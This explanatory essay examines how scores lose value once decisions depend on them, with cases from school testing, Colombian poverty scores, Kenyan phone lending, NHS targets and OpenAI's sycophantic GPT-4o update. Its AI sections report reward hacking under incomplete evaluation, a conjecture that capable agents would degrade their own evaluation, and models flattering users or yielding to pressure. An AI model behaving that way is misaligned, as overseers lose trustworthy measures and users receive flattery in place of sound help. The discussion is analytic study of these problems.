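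A school that understands this can raise its threshold. Suppose a place is worth the price of 100 books, and the school wants children from homes that originally had more than 150. If it sets the threshold at 150, families with between 50 and 150 books will buy enough to qualify. If it sets the threshold at 250, only families that started with more than 150 will find it worthwhile to qualify, so the school admits the children it wanted. But many deserving families then have to buy books that nobody will read.

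Hardt and colleagues prove a general version of this result and give an efficient method for finding a nearly optimal threshold from examples. They also tested their approach on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, where it classified spam more accurately than a standard method, even when spammers gamed the filter only a little and the assumptions about how hard it was to game were only roughly right.

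The raised threshold works in the school example because every family has the same limit on how many books it would buy. If some families would buy 200, they could get in with only 51 books of their own, and no threshold would separate them from the homes the school wants. The lender has the same problem, because people differ in how much they manipulate and the approver cannot see how much each person did.

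For less regular costs, Hardt and colleagues show that even approximating the best rule is computationally intractable under standard assumptions. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that it is also hard to find a rule that is merely better than its close neighbours. Hardt and colleagues say that keeping the rule secret is not a robust alternative, because it may leak and outsiders can often work it out from past decisions.

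### Work that the score does not cover

Giving a score decision weight can do harm even when the score is perfectly accurate and nobody falsifies anything. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed this for jobs with several parts, only some of which an employer can measure. One of their examples is the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and other things standardized tests do not cover.

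Their proof concerns a builder renovating a home. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not whether the builder is careful and gives good advice. Suppose the builder is content to work ten hours a day for a fixed fee, and the value of a day is the hours of careful attention multiplied by the hours spent on speed. If asked to divide the day equally, the builder produces a value of 5 × 5 = 25. If the homeowner then adds a bonus for speed, however small, an hour spent on speed earns more than an hour of careful attention, so the builder spends all ten hours on speed and the value falls to zero.

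Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best contract of this kind contains no bonus if neglecting the unmeasured work would make the job worthless. This holds even if speed is measured perfectly. The proof assumes that the builder will do some work without a bonus and finds an hour on either task equally tiring. If work on one task made the other easier, a bonus would be more attractive. An employer can also give the measurable tasks to a worker with strong incentives and the rest to a worker on a fixed wage.

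The theory fits some facts about how firms pay people. Fast-food chains at the time let franchisees keep at least 90% of sales, but the managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically received no explicit incentive. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that a manager who does not own the restaurant would respond to such an incentive by chasing current sales at the expense of the restaurant's long-term value, which is hard to measure.

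Measuring more of the work is an obvious remedy, but the people who know how to measure it may be the ones being evaluated. In the model from *Relying on the Metrics of Evaluated Agents* (Wang, Jordan and colleagues, 2025), workers prefer to reveal metrics that distinguish the hardest tasks from the rest and to conceal metrics that would identify the easiest.

### AI agents under limited evaluation

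*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument to AI agents. An agent divides limited computation among many aspects of its work, and its evaluation covers only some of them. Its behaviour depends partly on the evaluation and partly on what its developers want, but only their wishes affect the aspects that the evaluation leaves out. Wang and Huang prove that these aspects receive less effort than they should, whatever the training method, as long as the evaluation has some influence.

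The proof gives the direction of the distortion but not its size, which can be small. Suppose two aspects matter equally, the evaluation covers one of them, and the quality of each is the square root of the effort spent on it. If the evaluation accounts for half the influence on the agent, 80% of the effort goes to the covered aspect, and total quality is 5% below the best possible. If it accounts for 90%, nearly all the effort goes to the covered aspect, and total quality is 23% below the best possible. An agent that takes its developers' aims seriously can therefore do nearly as well as possible under an incomplete evaluation.

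Wang and Huang also expect the problem to get worse as agents gain tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. Ten tools form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. Unless spending on evaluation grows with the square of the number of tools, the share of aspects it covers falls towards zero. This calculation counts every interaction equally, though many may hardly matter. They propose testing the prediction by giving the same model more tools and measuring the quality of what the evaluation leaves out, but they don't report running this experiment.

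One objection to this argument is that a single score for the whole task could cover all the interactions at once. Wang and Huang reply that a single number contains too little information. This reply is unconvincing, because a score that weighted every aspect exactly as the developers do would cause no distortion. Distortion comes from what the score omits or weights wrongly, which may be a great deal in practice.

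Wang and Huang suggest that an agent above some threshold of capability would go beyond neglecting what the evaluation misses and put part of its effort into degrading the evaluation, for example by producing work that is harder to assess. They reason that further effort on the task brings smaller and smaller returns, until weakening the evaluation brings larger ones. They present this threshold as a conjecture and have not proved that it exists in general. Their argument also needs assumptions that they call plausible but not undeniable.

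### Strategic responses and training

The borrowers in the lender model know the rule and decide how far to manipulate. They respond to the weight they believe the score has, so they may start before the lender uses the score or continue after the lender stops using it. They don't need to know the rule fully. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) studies people who only partly understand the rule, put in enough effort to be fairly sure of passing, and don't care about scoring higher.

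A training process can produce the same result without any such knowledge. In the earlier example of four programs, the test result was the reward, so training reinforced the program that merely contained the expected outputs, with a weight of 0.5. That weight would have been 0.1 if the tests had made up only a fifth of the reward, and zero if the developers had left them out. The decision weight is in the reward formula, and the model can be unaware of it. Wang and Huang's theorem is compatible with this, since it requires only that the agent behave as if it were maximizing something. A model also doesn't need to know the rule when a company uses a test, like the honesty test mentioned earlier, only to choose which version to release.

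Lowering a score's weight affects manipulation differently in lending and in training. A borrower stops manipulating the score when the next point would cost more than it brings in. In training, even a small push toward a higher score can build up over thousands of steps unless something opposes it, such as the penalty for drifting from the starting model. With that penalty, Gans's three answers follow the same pattern as the loans. Cutting the score's weight to a quarter has the same effect as making the penalty four times as strong, which raised average quality from 0.555 to 0.850 in the earlier calculation. At a weight of zero, the model stays at its starting average quality of 0.743.

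The right remedy also depends on whether the manipulation comes from strategic responses or from training. Hiding the rule from borrowers may reduce manipulation for a while, but hiding the reward from a model does not affect the training algorithm, which still uses it. Telling a model that a test does not count will not help either if the result is part of its reward. Removing the result from the reward would help, though it might not reassure a person who believes the score still counts.

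### When improving is the cheapest way to score

In the lender and school models, raising a score is pure waste. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) argues, however, that some of the effort people make to score well is what the evaluator wants. A rule that nobody could influence would prevent gaming but also give nobody a reason to improve.

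In their example, a teacher grades a class on a test and on homework. An hour of cheating adds three points to the test mark, and an hour of copying adds three points to the homework mark. An hour of studying adds two points to each. If only the test counted, the student would cheat to gain three points instead of two. But if both marks count equally, an hour of studying adds four points in total, while either kind of cheating adds three. When points add up this way, the student studies as long as the test makes up between one third and two thirds of the grade.

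No choice of weights can make studying worthwhile if it raises the marks too slowly. Suppose an hour of studying adds only one point to each mark. The student can get the same two points from 20 minutes of cheating and 20 minutes of copying, then use the remaining 20 minutes to raise either mark further. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that weighting fails only when a quicker mixture of other activities can replace studying in this way. Otherwise, a simple weighted sum of the marks can reward studying.

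This changes the advice about decision weight. The student spends a fixed number of hours on raising the grade, so how the student divides them depends only on the balance between the two marks, not on how much the whole grade counts. A second measure helps if real improvement raises both measures and each form of cheating raises only one. For example, a restaurant can pay for good reviews or pay people to check in, but better food brings both good reviews and visitors. The advantage disappears if somebody finds a trick that raises both measures faster than improvement does.

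The teacher also has to know roughly how well cheating works, which may be difficult when students keep finding new ways to do it. Still, the result limits the general claim. Giving a score decision weight creates a motive to raise it by whatever method is easiest, and this does harm when that method doesn't produce the improvement the approver wanted.

### Whether the proxy itself is at fault

Philosophers disagree about what goes wrong in these cases. In a 2024 paper, Nguyen uses the term *value capture* for the replacement of complex values by a simplified metric. According to Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization*, Nguyen objects to this because the metric distorts those values. Neth agrees that something goes wrong but doubts that distortion is enough to explain it. Every proxy leaves something out by definition, and a proxy can still help people decide when the full value is too complicated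 to measure. Neth therefore asks when maximizing a proxy leads to bad outcomes.

One of Neth's examples is a world with only two good things, happiness and beauty, which compete for limited resources. True value is the sum of the two, but the proxy counts only happiness. Maximizing the proxy leads to 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. The world's value therefore drops from 6 to 4.25 if it began with three units of each good, but rises from 4 to 4.25 if it began with two of each. The proxy and the final state are the same in both cases, so whether maximizing the proxy does harm depends on how much of the neglected good the world had at the start.

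Neth generalizes this into a condition under which maximizing a proxy will eventually make things worse than they are now. The world must currently contain more than the minimum of something the proxy ignores, and every achievable world with only the minimum must be worse than the present one. Things get worse because maximizing the proxy moves every available resource away from whatever the proxy ignores. For instance, a university department that maximizes its number of publications will eventually sacrifice their significance.

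This condition avoids two problems that Neth finds in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition. Their theorem guarantees harm only if the neglected good can fall far enough. Their condition also excludes any true objective with a lower limit on its value, although maximizing a proxy can plainly do harm in such cases too.

On this account, the main problem is maximizing the proxy. "Using proxies might be okay if you don't optimize too hard," Neth writes, which is close to the advice about weight that follows from the lender model. But Neth's result describes only the end point of maximization and doesn't show how soon the harm begins. Neth's model also leaves out people who respond strategically to the proxy, as the borrowers do in the lender model.

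The two philosophers may disagree less than they appear to. Someone might buy a step counter, walk more and become healthier, but come to care about the count and stop enjoying the walk. The proxy has done only good if health is all that matters, but if caring about the right things also matters, as the worry about distortion suggests, the walker has lost something that no health check would detect. Neth's framework can account for this loss, because the true objective can include anything of value, even the quality of a person's own values. Neth presents the result as support for the idea that value capture is often bad.

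They disagree more about whether a proxy can be harmless. Neth argues that it can, if people stop optimizing once the true objective begins to fall and then look for a better proxy. But they have to notice the fall, which may come late or have some other cause. A walker who now cares only about the count will find it hard to notice.

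## School tests, poverty scores and hospital targets once they carried stakes

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) is a held-out measure of what American pupils learn. It tests samples of pupils across the country and has no stakes for pupils, teachers or schools. States also run their own tests, and in the 1990s several began to reward and punish schools based on the scores. If scores rise much faster on the state test than on NAEP, some of the improvement is probably specific to the state test.

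### Texas and Kentucky

Pupils had to pass the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS) to graduate from high school, and the state's schools used the scores in evaluating teachers and principals and sometimes in setting their pay. Scores rose so quickly that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared the gains with Texas pupils' results on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP).

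Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores on the TAAS rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations, depending on the pupils' racial or ethnic group. On NAEP they rose by 0.13 for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of colour, roughly in line with the rest of the country. For comparison, small classes in Tennessee raised third-grade reading scores by about 0.25. The exception was fourth-grade mathematics, where Texas clearly beat the national trend on NAEP, with gains of 0.25 to 0.43 over four years. The TAAS gains in mathematics were still much larger.

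The two tests also showed opposite trends in the gap between white and black pupils, which mattered a great deal to the state. The gap on the TAAS was shrinking fast, and by 1998 it was about half the size of the gap on NAEP. The NAEP gap in fourth-grade reading was a full standard deviation and had grown slightly.

NAEP works as a held-out measure partly because schools have nothing to gain by preparing for it. Trained outsiders usually administer it, whereas Texas teachers gave the TAAS to their own pupils. Each pupil also answers only some of the NAEP questions, so the test can cover far more of a subject. The TAAS had new questions every year, but they closely resembled the old ones, which the state published. Pupils may try less hard on a test that doesn't count, but Klein and colleagues expect the effect to stay fairly constant over time. If so, it lowers the scores without distorting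 the trend.

Klein and colleagues also gave three other tests, in mathematics and science, to about 2,000 fifth-graders at 20 Texas schools. Pupils who did well on the TAAS tended to do well on these too (correlations of 0.42 to 0.53). But schools' average TAAS scores had little or no correlation with their averages on the other tests (−0.07 to 0.21), although school averages on those tests correlated strongly with each other (0.71 to 0.88). Differences in how hard schools prepared for the TAAS would produce this pattern, much as unequal gaming ability misleads the lender in Frankel and Kartik's model. However, the 20 schools were not a representative sample, and Klein and colleagues are reluctant to draw conclusions from them.

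Kentucky's results weaken the objection, made in Education Next's *RAND versus RAND*, that scores should rise faster on a test that matches the state's curriculum than on a generic one. The designers of Kentucky's test, KIRIS, had partly modelled it on NAEP's frameworks. The state paid rewards to successful schools and could take over those whose scores fell or repeatedly failed to rise, according to FairTest's *Kentucky's Assessment Program*. Koretz and Barron's 1998 evaluation, which Klein and colleagues cite, found large KIRIS gains in fourth-grade reading from 1992 to 1994 but no corresponding gain on NAEP. In mathematics, Kentucky's NAEP gains were about a quarter as large as its KIRIS gains and typical of other states.

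In a survey by Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996), *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*, Kentucky's teachers similarly attributed their schools' first gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to improved knowledge or skills.

Koretz explained the mechanism in Education Week (2008) by comparing a test to an opinion poll, since both use a small sample to represent something larger. Suppose a subject has 100 topics, the test reliably covers 40, and pupils know 60% of the tested topics and 60% of the untested ones. Teachers then shift their time so that pupils learn 12 more tested topics and 12 fewer untested ones. The score rises from 60% to 90%, but pupils still know 60 topics in total. Koretz (2005) argues in *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores* that matching a test to the curriculum does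 not prevent inflation, because scores can be inflated this way even when every tested topic is worth learning.

The held-out measure, NAEP, carried no stakes but was also flawed. Kentucky's average NAEP reading score rose from 211.6 in 1994 to 217.5 in 1998, but Wise pointed out that the share of pupils left out of the average also rose, from 3.9% to 8.9%. If the excluded pupils would have scored poorly, part of the gain came from their absence. Wise estimated how large that part was by using those pupils' results on KIRIS, the test that carried stakes.

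More recent gaps are smaller. In *Two Watches*, reardon, Ho and Min (2026) found that state scores outpaced NAEP by an average of about 0.05 standard deviations every two years between 2009 and 2024. The Texas reading gap works out at roughly 0.09 to 0.17 every two years. After correcting for random error, reardon and colleagues estimate a correlation of 0.74 to 0.83 between the two trends, so states that improve on their own tests mostly improve on NAEP as well. State tests with stakes have therefore exaggerated progress, but they still provide a good deal of information about it.

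It is harder to establish how much of the gap comes from the stakes. Even real learning carries over only partly from one test to another, so Koretz and Hamilton (2003), in *Teachers' Responses to High-Stakes Testing and the Validity of Gains*, consider a simple comparison of trends useful only when the difference is very large. The reading results in Texas and Kentucky meet that standard better than the recent average does. In *Dan Koretz's Big Con*, published in Nonpartisan Education Review, a critic of Koretz accepts that score inflation is real and common but disputes that stakes cause it, because it also occurs on tests without stakes. The comparison with NAEP cannot settle this, because the TAAS was also more predictable and teachers administered it themselves. Stakes give schools a reason to exploit those features, which make inflation possible.

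### A sudden break in Colombia's poverty scores

Most institutions have nothing like NAEP to check their scores against. But when approval depends on a threshold, the scores themselves can contain evidence of manipulation.

In the early 1990s, Colombia set up a census of the poor called SISBEN, which used information about each household, such as the condition of its home, to calculate a poverty score. Households with low enough scores were eligible for social programmes, including health insurance. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2011) found only suspicious timing in the early data, with more interviews around local elections. After local officials received the formula for the score, a sharp break appeared in the distribution of scores exactly at the eligibility threshold. The break was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive, which suggests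 that some politicians were handing out eligibility to win votes.

Suppose honest scoring would put about 1,000 households at each score near the threshold. Poverty does not change abruptly at whatever number a government chooses, so honest scores just below the threshold should be about as common as those just above it. If investigators find 1,300 households just below and 700 just above, the simplest explanation is that about 300 scores were shifted below the threshold so that the households would qualify. This explanation is more convincing if the break was absent before anyone could aim at the threshold and if no similar break appears at scores that don't affect eligibility.

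Bunching shows that scores responded to the threshold, but the response can be genuine, as some of the extra queries at the medical-device company may have been. Investigators need other evidence, such as the content of the queries, to tell whether it was. In Colombia an innocent explanation is hard to find, because households would have had to become slightly poorer, just enough to qualify, at about the time officials learned the formula.

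The absence of bunching is weaker evidence, because scores can be manipulated without producing it. Someone who lowers a score far below the threshold doesn't add to the cases right beside it, and a score that counts in proportion, as in the lender model, has no threshold to check. Officials who didn't know the formula could also have altered answers without being able to target a precise score. Some of the change in Colombia may therefore have been in how visible the manipulation was.

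The SISBEN score already decided eligibility before officials had the formula, so the stakes explain their motive but not the timing of the break. The formula let them act on that motive efficiently. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites Camacho and Conover's estimate that the sums involved were equivalent to 7% of Colombia's national health and social security budget.

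Colombia later made it harder to get away with false answers. According to Karisma, in SISBEN's fourth version the government changed the formula to predict a household's capacity to earn income and arranged to check people's answers against 34 public and private databases.

### Paying people in Kenya to look rich

Björkegren and colleagues wanted to know whether a rule could stay accurate after everyone had learned it. They worked in Kenya, where phone apps grant small loans based on how applicants use their phones, and borrowers had begun to learn which habits raise their credit limits. With a research centre in Nairobi, they built a similar app and recruited 1,557 people to install it. Regulations kept them from offering loans, so they paid participants based on characteristics the app inferred from their behaviour.

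In some weeks the app recorded calls, texts and other activity without rewarding any of it. The researchers used these records, a survey of each person's income and a short intelligence test to fit an ordinary prediction rule. In other weeks, the app offered randomly chosen people money for one specific behaviour, such as 3 shillings for every text they sent. Their responses showed how easy each behaviour was to change. Each additional US cent per text brought about 25 more texts, whereas a cent for each person called during working hours raised the number of people called by only 0.5. As in the lender model, people differed in gaming ability, and those at the 90th percentile found manipulation 2.5 times as easy as those at the 10th.

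The researchers used these estimates to build a second rule, with weights chosen to predict best after people had responded to them. To predict income, the ordinary rule added 0.63 cents to the payment for each outgoing call and deducted 0.40 cents for each outgoing text. The manipulation-aware rule still added 0.54 cents per call but deducted only 0.11 cents per text, because people can easily change how much they text.

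In the final stage, people could earn up to 1,000 shillings (about ten US dollars) if the app guessed that they had, for example, a high income. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two rules and either showed them the formula or told them only what the app was guessing. The table gives the typical payment error for income, intelligence and phone activity combined.

| Condition | Ordinary rule | Manipulation-aware rule |
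|---|---|---|
| No reward for behaviour | $3.70 | $3.75 |
| Reward, formula hidden | $4.00 | $3.80 |
| Reward, formula shown | $4.93 | $4.31 |

The ordinary rule was slightly better when nobody had a reason to manipulate it. Showing people the formula raised the ordinary rule's error by 23%, and the manipulation-aware rule's error was then 13% lower than the ordinary rule's. Moving from a hidden ordinary rule to a published manipulation-aware one would raise an institution's error by only about 8%.

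Hiding the formula helped because people guessed badly. High earners in the sample made more calls and sent fewer texts. People who had to imitate them without seeing the formula seemed to do the reverse, though that estimate is very imprecise. In real lending, borrowers would have more than a week to learn from their results and from each other.

A common alternative is to refit the ordinary rule after each round of manipulation, but this can take a long time to work. In a simulation that Björkegren and colleagues chose to show how standard methods fail, a rule refitted to all past data took over a thousand rounds to come close to the best one. A rule refitted to only the latest data never stopped switching between high and low weight on the behaviour that was easiest to fake.

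The experiment is good evidence that disclosing a rule makes it easier to game, but weaker evidence about how much the remedy helps. When people were shown the formula, the comparison used 252 weekly observations for the ordinary rule and 216 for the other. For income alone, the errors were closer, at $3.87 and $3.66. Neither rule was accurate even before gaming, because phone use explained only about 2% of the differences in income, and the typical error was larger than the average payment of about $3. Sending fewer texts also doesn't make anyone richer, so the experiment can't show what happens when some of the effort to raise a score is worthwhile.

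Few institutions could afford to pay people to attack their rules in this way, so Björkegren and colleagues asked 177 people, including academics and online survey workers, to predict how easily Kenyans would change each behaviour. They overestimated how easy manipulation was, but their predictions had a correlation of 0.75 with the measured costs of changing each behaviour. Asking well-informed people might therefore be enough to identify the riskiest inputs.

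### English hospitals that met their targets

English hospitals show that a metric with sanctions attached can produce much of the intended improvement. In 2000 the maximum wait for planned hospital treatment was 18 months. According to OHE, a health economics research organisation, the government lowered it to 15 months in 2002, 12 in 2003, 9 in 2004 and 6 in 2005. Each year from 2001 to 2005, the government also published a rating of zero to three stars for each of the NHS trusts, which run hospitals and other services. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*, call this "naming and shaming", and critics called the whole regime "targets and terror".

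In *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008) compared England with Scotland, which had the same kind of health service but did not adopt the regime. They subtracted the change in Scotland from the change in England. For instance, if the share of patients waiting over six months had fallen by ten percentage points in England and two in Scotland, they would have credited the regime with a fall of eight points. The shares waiting over 6, 9 and 12 months in England all fell relative to Scotland. They found a fall in both published and unpublished data, though its size differed between the two.

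The target apparently did not lead hospitals to shorten the longest waits by making other patients wait longer. The University of Bristol's *Do Waiting time targets work?* found that shorter waits, which were not the focus of the policy, fell too. Later research that added data on individual English hospitals found no apparent decline in less closely monitored aspects of care. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory gives reason to look for such a decline, but researchers can find it only in aspects of care that somebody recorded.

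Reported performance improved on the key targets, but *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (2006) suggests that some trusts achieved this partly by manipulating data. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) criticizes the regime for assuming that a measured part can stand for the whole and that gaming does not matter. It compares the regime to the Soviet system of targets, which also had early success but later collapsed. Propper and colleagues' comparison does not rule out some exaggeration, because falsified hospital records could have affected both the published and the unpublished data. Campbell's law is compatible with these mixed results, since pressure to corrupt an indicator can exist alongside real improvement.

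Nobody seems to have measured how hard it was for an English hospital to shorten a wait compared with faking one. Real improvement seems often to have been the more practical choice, probably mainly because hospitals had the means to treat more people. The King's Fund's *Strategies to reduce waiting times for elective care* associates the shorter waits of the 2000s mainly with a greater supply of care and better conditions within the health system. This also complicates the comparison with Scotland, because any extra growth in England's capacity would count as an effect of the targets.

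The metric was also unusually close to what patients wanted. Treating a patient sooner improves the score and shortens the patient's wait, whereas a pupil can learn to answer a particular kind of question without learning much of the subject. Tightening the target gradually may also have helped. A hospital whose longest wait was 16 months had a limited number of people to treat by 2002. Under an immediate six-month limit, it might have been able to comply only by falsifying its figures.

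Later experience fits the capacity explanation. The Nuffield Trust's *Improving access to treatment* (2024) reported that the English NHS was missing nine of its eleven waiting-time targets in June 2024. The star ratings had ended long before, so weaker sanctions may be part of the reason. The Nuffield Trust recommended setting fewer targets and basing them on how much care the service can provide. It also warned that targets can become irrelevant to organizations doing much better or much worse than required.

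## The ChatGPT update that passed its tests and flattered its users

Waiting-time targets worked in England partly because a shorter wait is close to what patients want. Users' approval of a chatbot is a less accurate measure of its helpfulness, because people may approve of flattery as well as help. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, after good results in its own tests and in a trial with users. Within days it withdrew the update because of the model's *sycophancy*, meaning that it flattered people or endorsed their views at the expense of accuracy or good judgement.

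OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. Late on Sunday, to limit the damage, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday 28 April it began to restore an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that when one user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". More seriously, the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

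### What changed in training

OpenAI combines several rewards in training, such as rewards for correctness, safety and popularity with users. The April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included fresher data and changed how the model used memories of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter OpenAI account from the same week, attributes the problem to an excessive focus on short-term feedback.

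OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and neither account compares the update with a version trained without the new reward. User approval had also shaped GPT-4o before April. The Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google* describes how OpenAI trained the model on the answers users preferred in head-to-head comparisons, which ChatGPT showed millions of times a day. Versions that relied heavily on these preferences improved little on internal tests of science or reasoning. Engineers kept using the preferences because people liked the model, although some staff warned that overusing them could make it unsafe. After the rollback, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that these included the version OpenAI had just restored. The new reward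 therefore probably strengthened an existing tendency.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on people's preferences has this effect. Suppose a model endorses a user's mistaken belief in 20% of its answers and corrects it in the rest, and the reward model scores every endorsement one point higher than every correction. Under the drift-penalty formula used earlier for Gans's three answers, the share of endorsements rises to 40% at λ = 1 and to 65% with a weaker penalty, λ = 0.5. If corrections score one point higher instead, the share falls to 8% at λ = 1. A model that starts out endorsing the mistake in 1% of its answers reaches only 3% when endorsements score one point higher and λ = 1.

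Shapira and colleagues tested whether publicly available reward models score sycophantic replies above truthful ones. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and for each one had a model write 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Choosing the best-scoring of many replies made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the others. Preference training can therefore make a model more truthful on most questions but more sycophantic on a large minority.

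Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is stronger when people rate answers to their own questions, because they may hold the mistaken belief that the answer should correct. ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings come from people in this position. The researchers did not test the conjecture or measure OpenAI's reward model.

### How OpenAI decided to launch

Engineers had built many candidate versions and narrowed them to the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users and compares their reactions. Users preferred the answers from a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it each day.

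OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use prepared sets of prompts to test skills such as mathematics, coding and conversation, generally looked good as well. The company also had experienced staff talk to the model and judge informally whether it behaved as it should. Some of them said that HH "felt" slightly off. They had no number to support this, because none of OpenAI's launch evaluations measured sycophancy, even though the company's published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged it.

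OpenAI says it then had to decide whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because users in the trial had responded well, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

User approval therefore affected the update at two stages. In training, it was part of the reward, so it influenced which answers the model learned to give. At launch, the A/B test results helped pick HH from the remaining candidates and then outweighed the testers' doubts.

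### Why the user trial missed the problem

The trial could not reliably catch errors the model had learned from user approval, because the trial relied on user approval too. Suppose users approve of 60% of frank answers and 70% of flattering ones, but frank answers help them 80% of the time and flattering ones 50%. If training on approval raises the share of flattering answers from 10% to 40%, approval rises from 61% to 64%, while the share of answers that help users falls from 77% to 68%.

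| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering answers | 10% | 40% |
| Answers users approve of | 61% | 64% |
| Answers that help | 77% | 68% |

A trial would show a gain of three points in approval, although the model has become nine points less helpful. Adding more users would make the estimate of that gain more precise, but it wouldn't reveal the loss because the trial measures only approval. OpenAI's actual trials used preferences between answers, usage patterns, and thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which was also a signal in the new reward. To catch the problem, a held-out measure would have needed different errors from the reward's. The offline evaluations had different errors, but they could miss flattery because a model can flatter its users and still solve mathematics problems.

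The length of the trial may also have mattered. OpenAI wrote that it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time, and praise that is pleasant once can become irritating when repeated. But the people who complained after the launch were OpenAI's most vocal users, who may have differed from the average person in the trial. HH may also have won partly because it was better in other ways. OpenAI has not published the trial's figures, which might show how much each factor contributed.

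### A missing test or misplaced authority

Perhaps the only problem was that OpenAI had no test for sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company's main conclusion was that it urgently needed such tests, which it had begun to develop. Its competitor Anthropic had built one in 2022. On this reading, OpenAI would have stopped the launch if it had seen a bad sycophancy score, and the weight it gave user approval was reasonable given what it knew.

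The competing explanation is that OpenAI had enough information but gave the approval figures more weight. OpenAI says that hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal testing. But if the people making the decision knew about the discussion, the lack of a sycophancy test does less to excuse them.

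OpenAI's description of its other evaluations also supports the second explanation. The company already had tests for hallucination and deception, but used them more to track progress than to block launches. A sycophancy test might have had just as little influence.

OpenAI could learn more by running its later sycophancy evaluation on the April candidates. If HH scored much worse than the version it replaced, the company would probably have had a clear warning from such a test. If both scored badly, HH might still have passed a rule that only compared each new model with the old one. These results wouldn't show whether anyone would have acted on a warning. The best evidence for that would be earlier launches in which testers objected or a behavioural score worsened while users were enthusiastic. If OpenAI usually held such models back, the missing test is the better explanation for April.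 If it usually released them, it gave user approval too much weight.

OpenAI promised changes that address both problems. It said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process, let more users try models early and give hands-on testing more weight. It also committed to blocking launches over qualitative concerns even when A/B tests look good. That commitment reduces the influence of user approval on launch decisions, if OpenAI keeps to it when testers have concerns about a model that users like. OpenAI also promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which replaces one measure of approval with another, though probably a better one.

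The pressure to please users continued. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the newer, safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

A launch in August 2026 shows how OpenAI weighs conflicting test results. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety report for ChatGPT's new default models, records that one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, did significantly worse than its predecessor in simulated conversations about self-harm, with the share of acceptable replies falling from 96.7% to 90.1%. OpenAI found no increase in undesirable replies in online experiments, and it released the model with a promise to keep monitoring it. Unlike in April 2025, the online experiments checked for harmful replies and not just user satisfaction. Even so, the release shows that a worse offline score still doesn't automatically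 block a launch.

### Sycophancy in current models

The same safety report has no section on sycophancy, but independent researchers measured it in many models during 2026. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, with extended reasoning switched off. The model first answered a question, then a scripted user pressed a different answer or a personal view three times. The table shows the share of conversations that ended with the model endorsing the user's position, excluding those where it endorsed that position from the start.

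| What the user pressed | Model endorsed it |
|---|---|
| A wrong answer about an established fact | 1.3% |
| A wrong answer to an easy logic puzzle | 6.4% |
| A wrong answer to a hard logic puzzle | 29.7% |
| An exact figure for something unknowable | 8.0% |
| One side of a contested policy | 13.1% |
| A personal choice | 77.0% |

On the hard puzzles, models gave in mostly when they could not solve the puzzle themselves. They adopted the wrong answer in 35.5% of those conversations, but in only 3.5% of those where they could solve it. Yang and colleagues reran two of the models with maximum reasoning, and neither gave in on any hard puzzle. Emotional appeals and bad arguments worked no better than plain repetition.

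Personal choices are the category closest to the complaints about GPT-4o, but the 77% is hard to interpret because these questions have no correct answer and supporting someone's decision can be reasonable. The figure measures how readily models shift toward the user's preference, but not how often this is bad advice.

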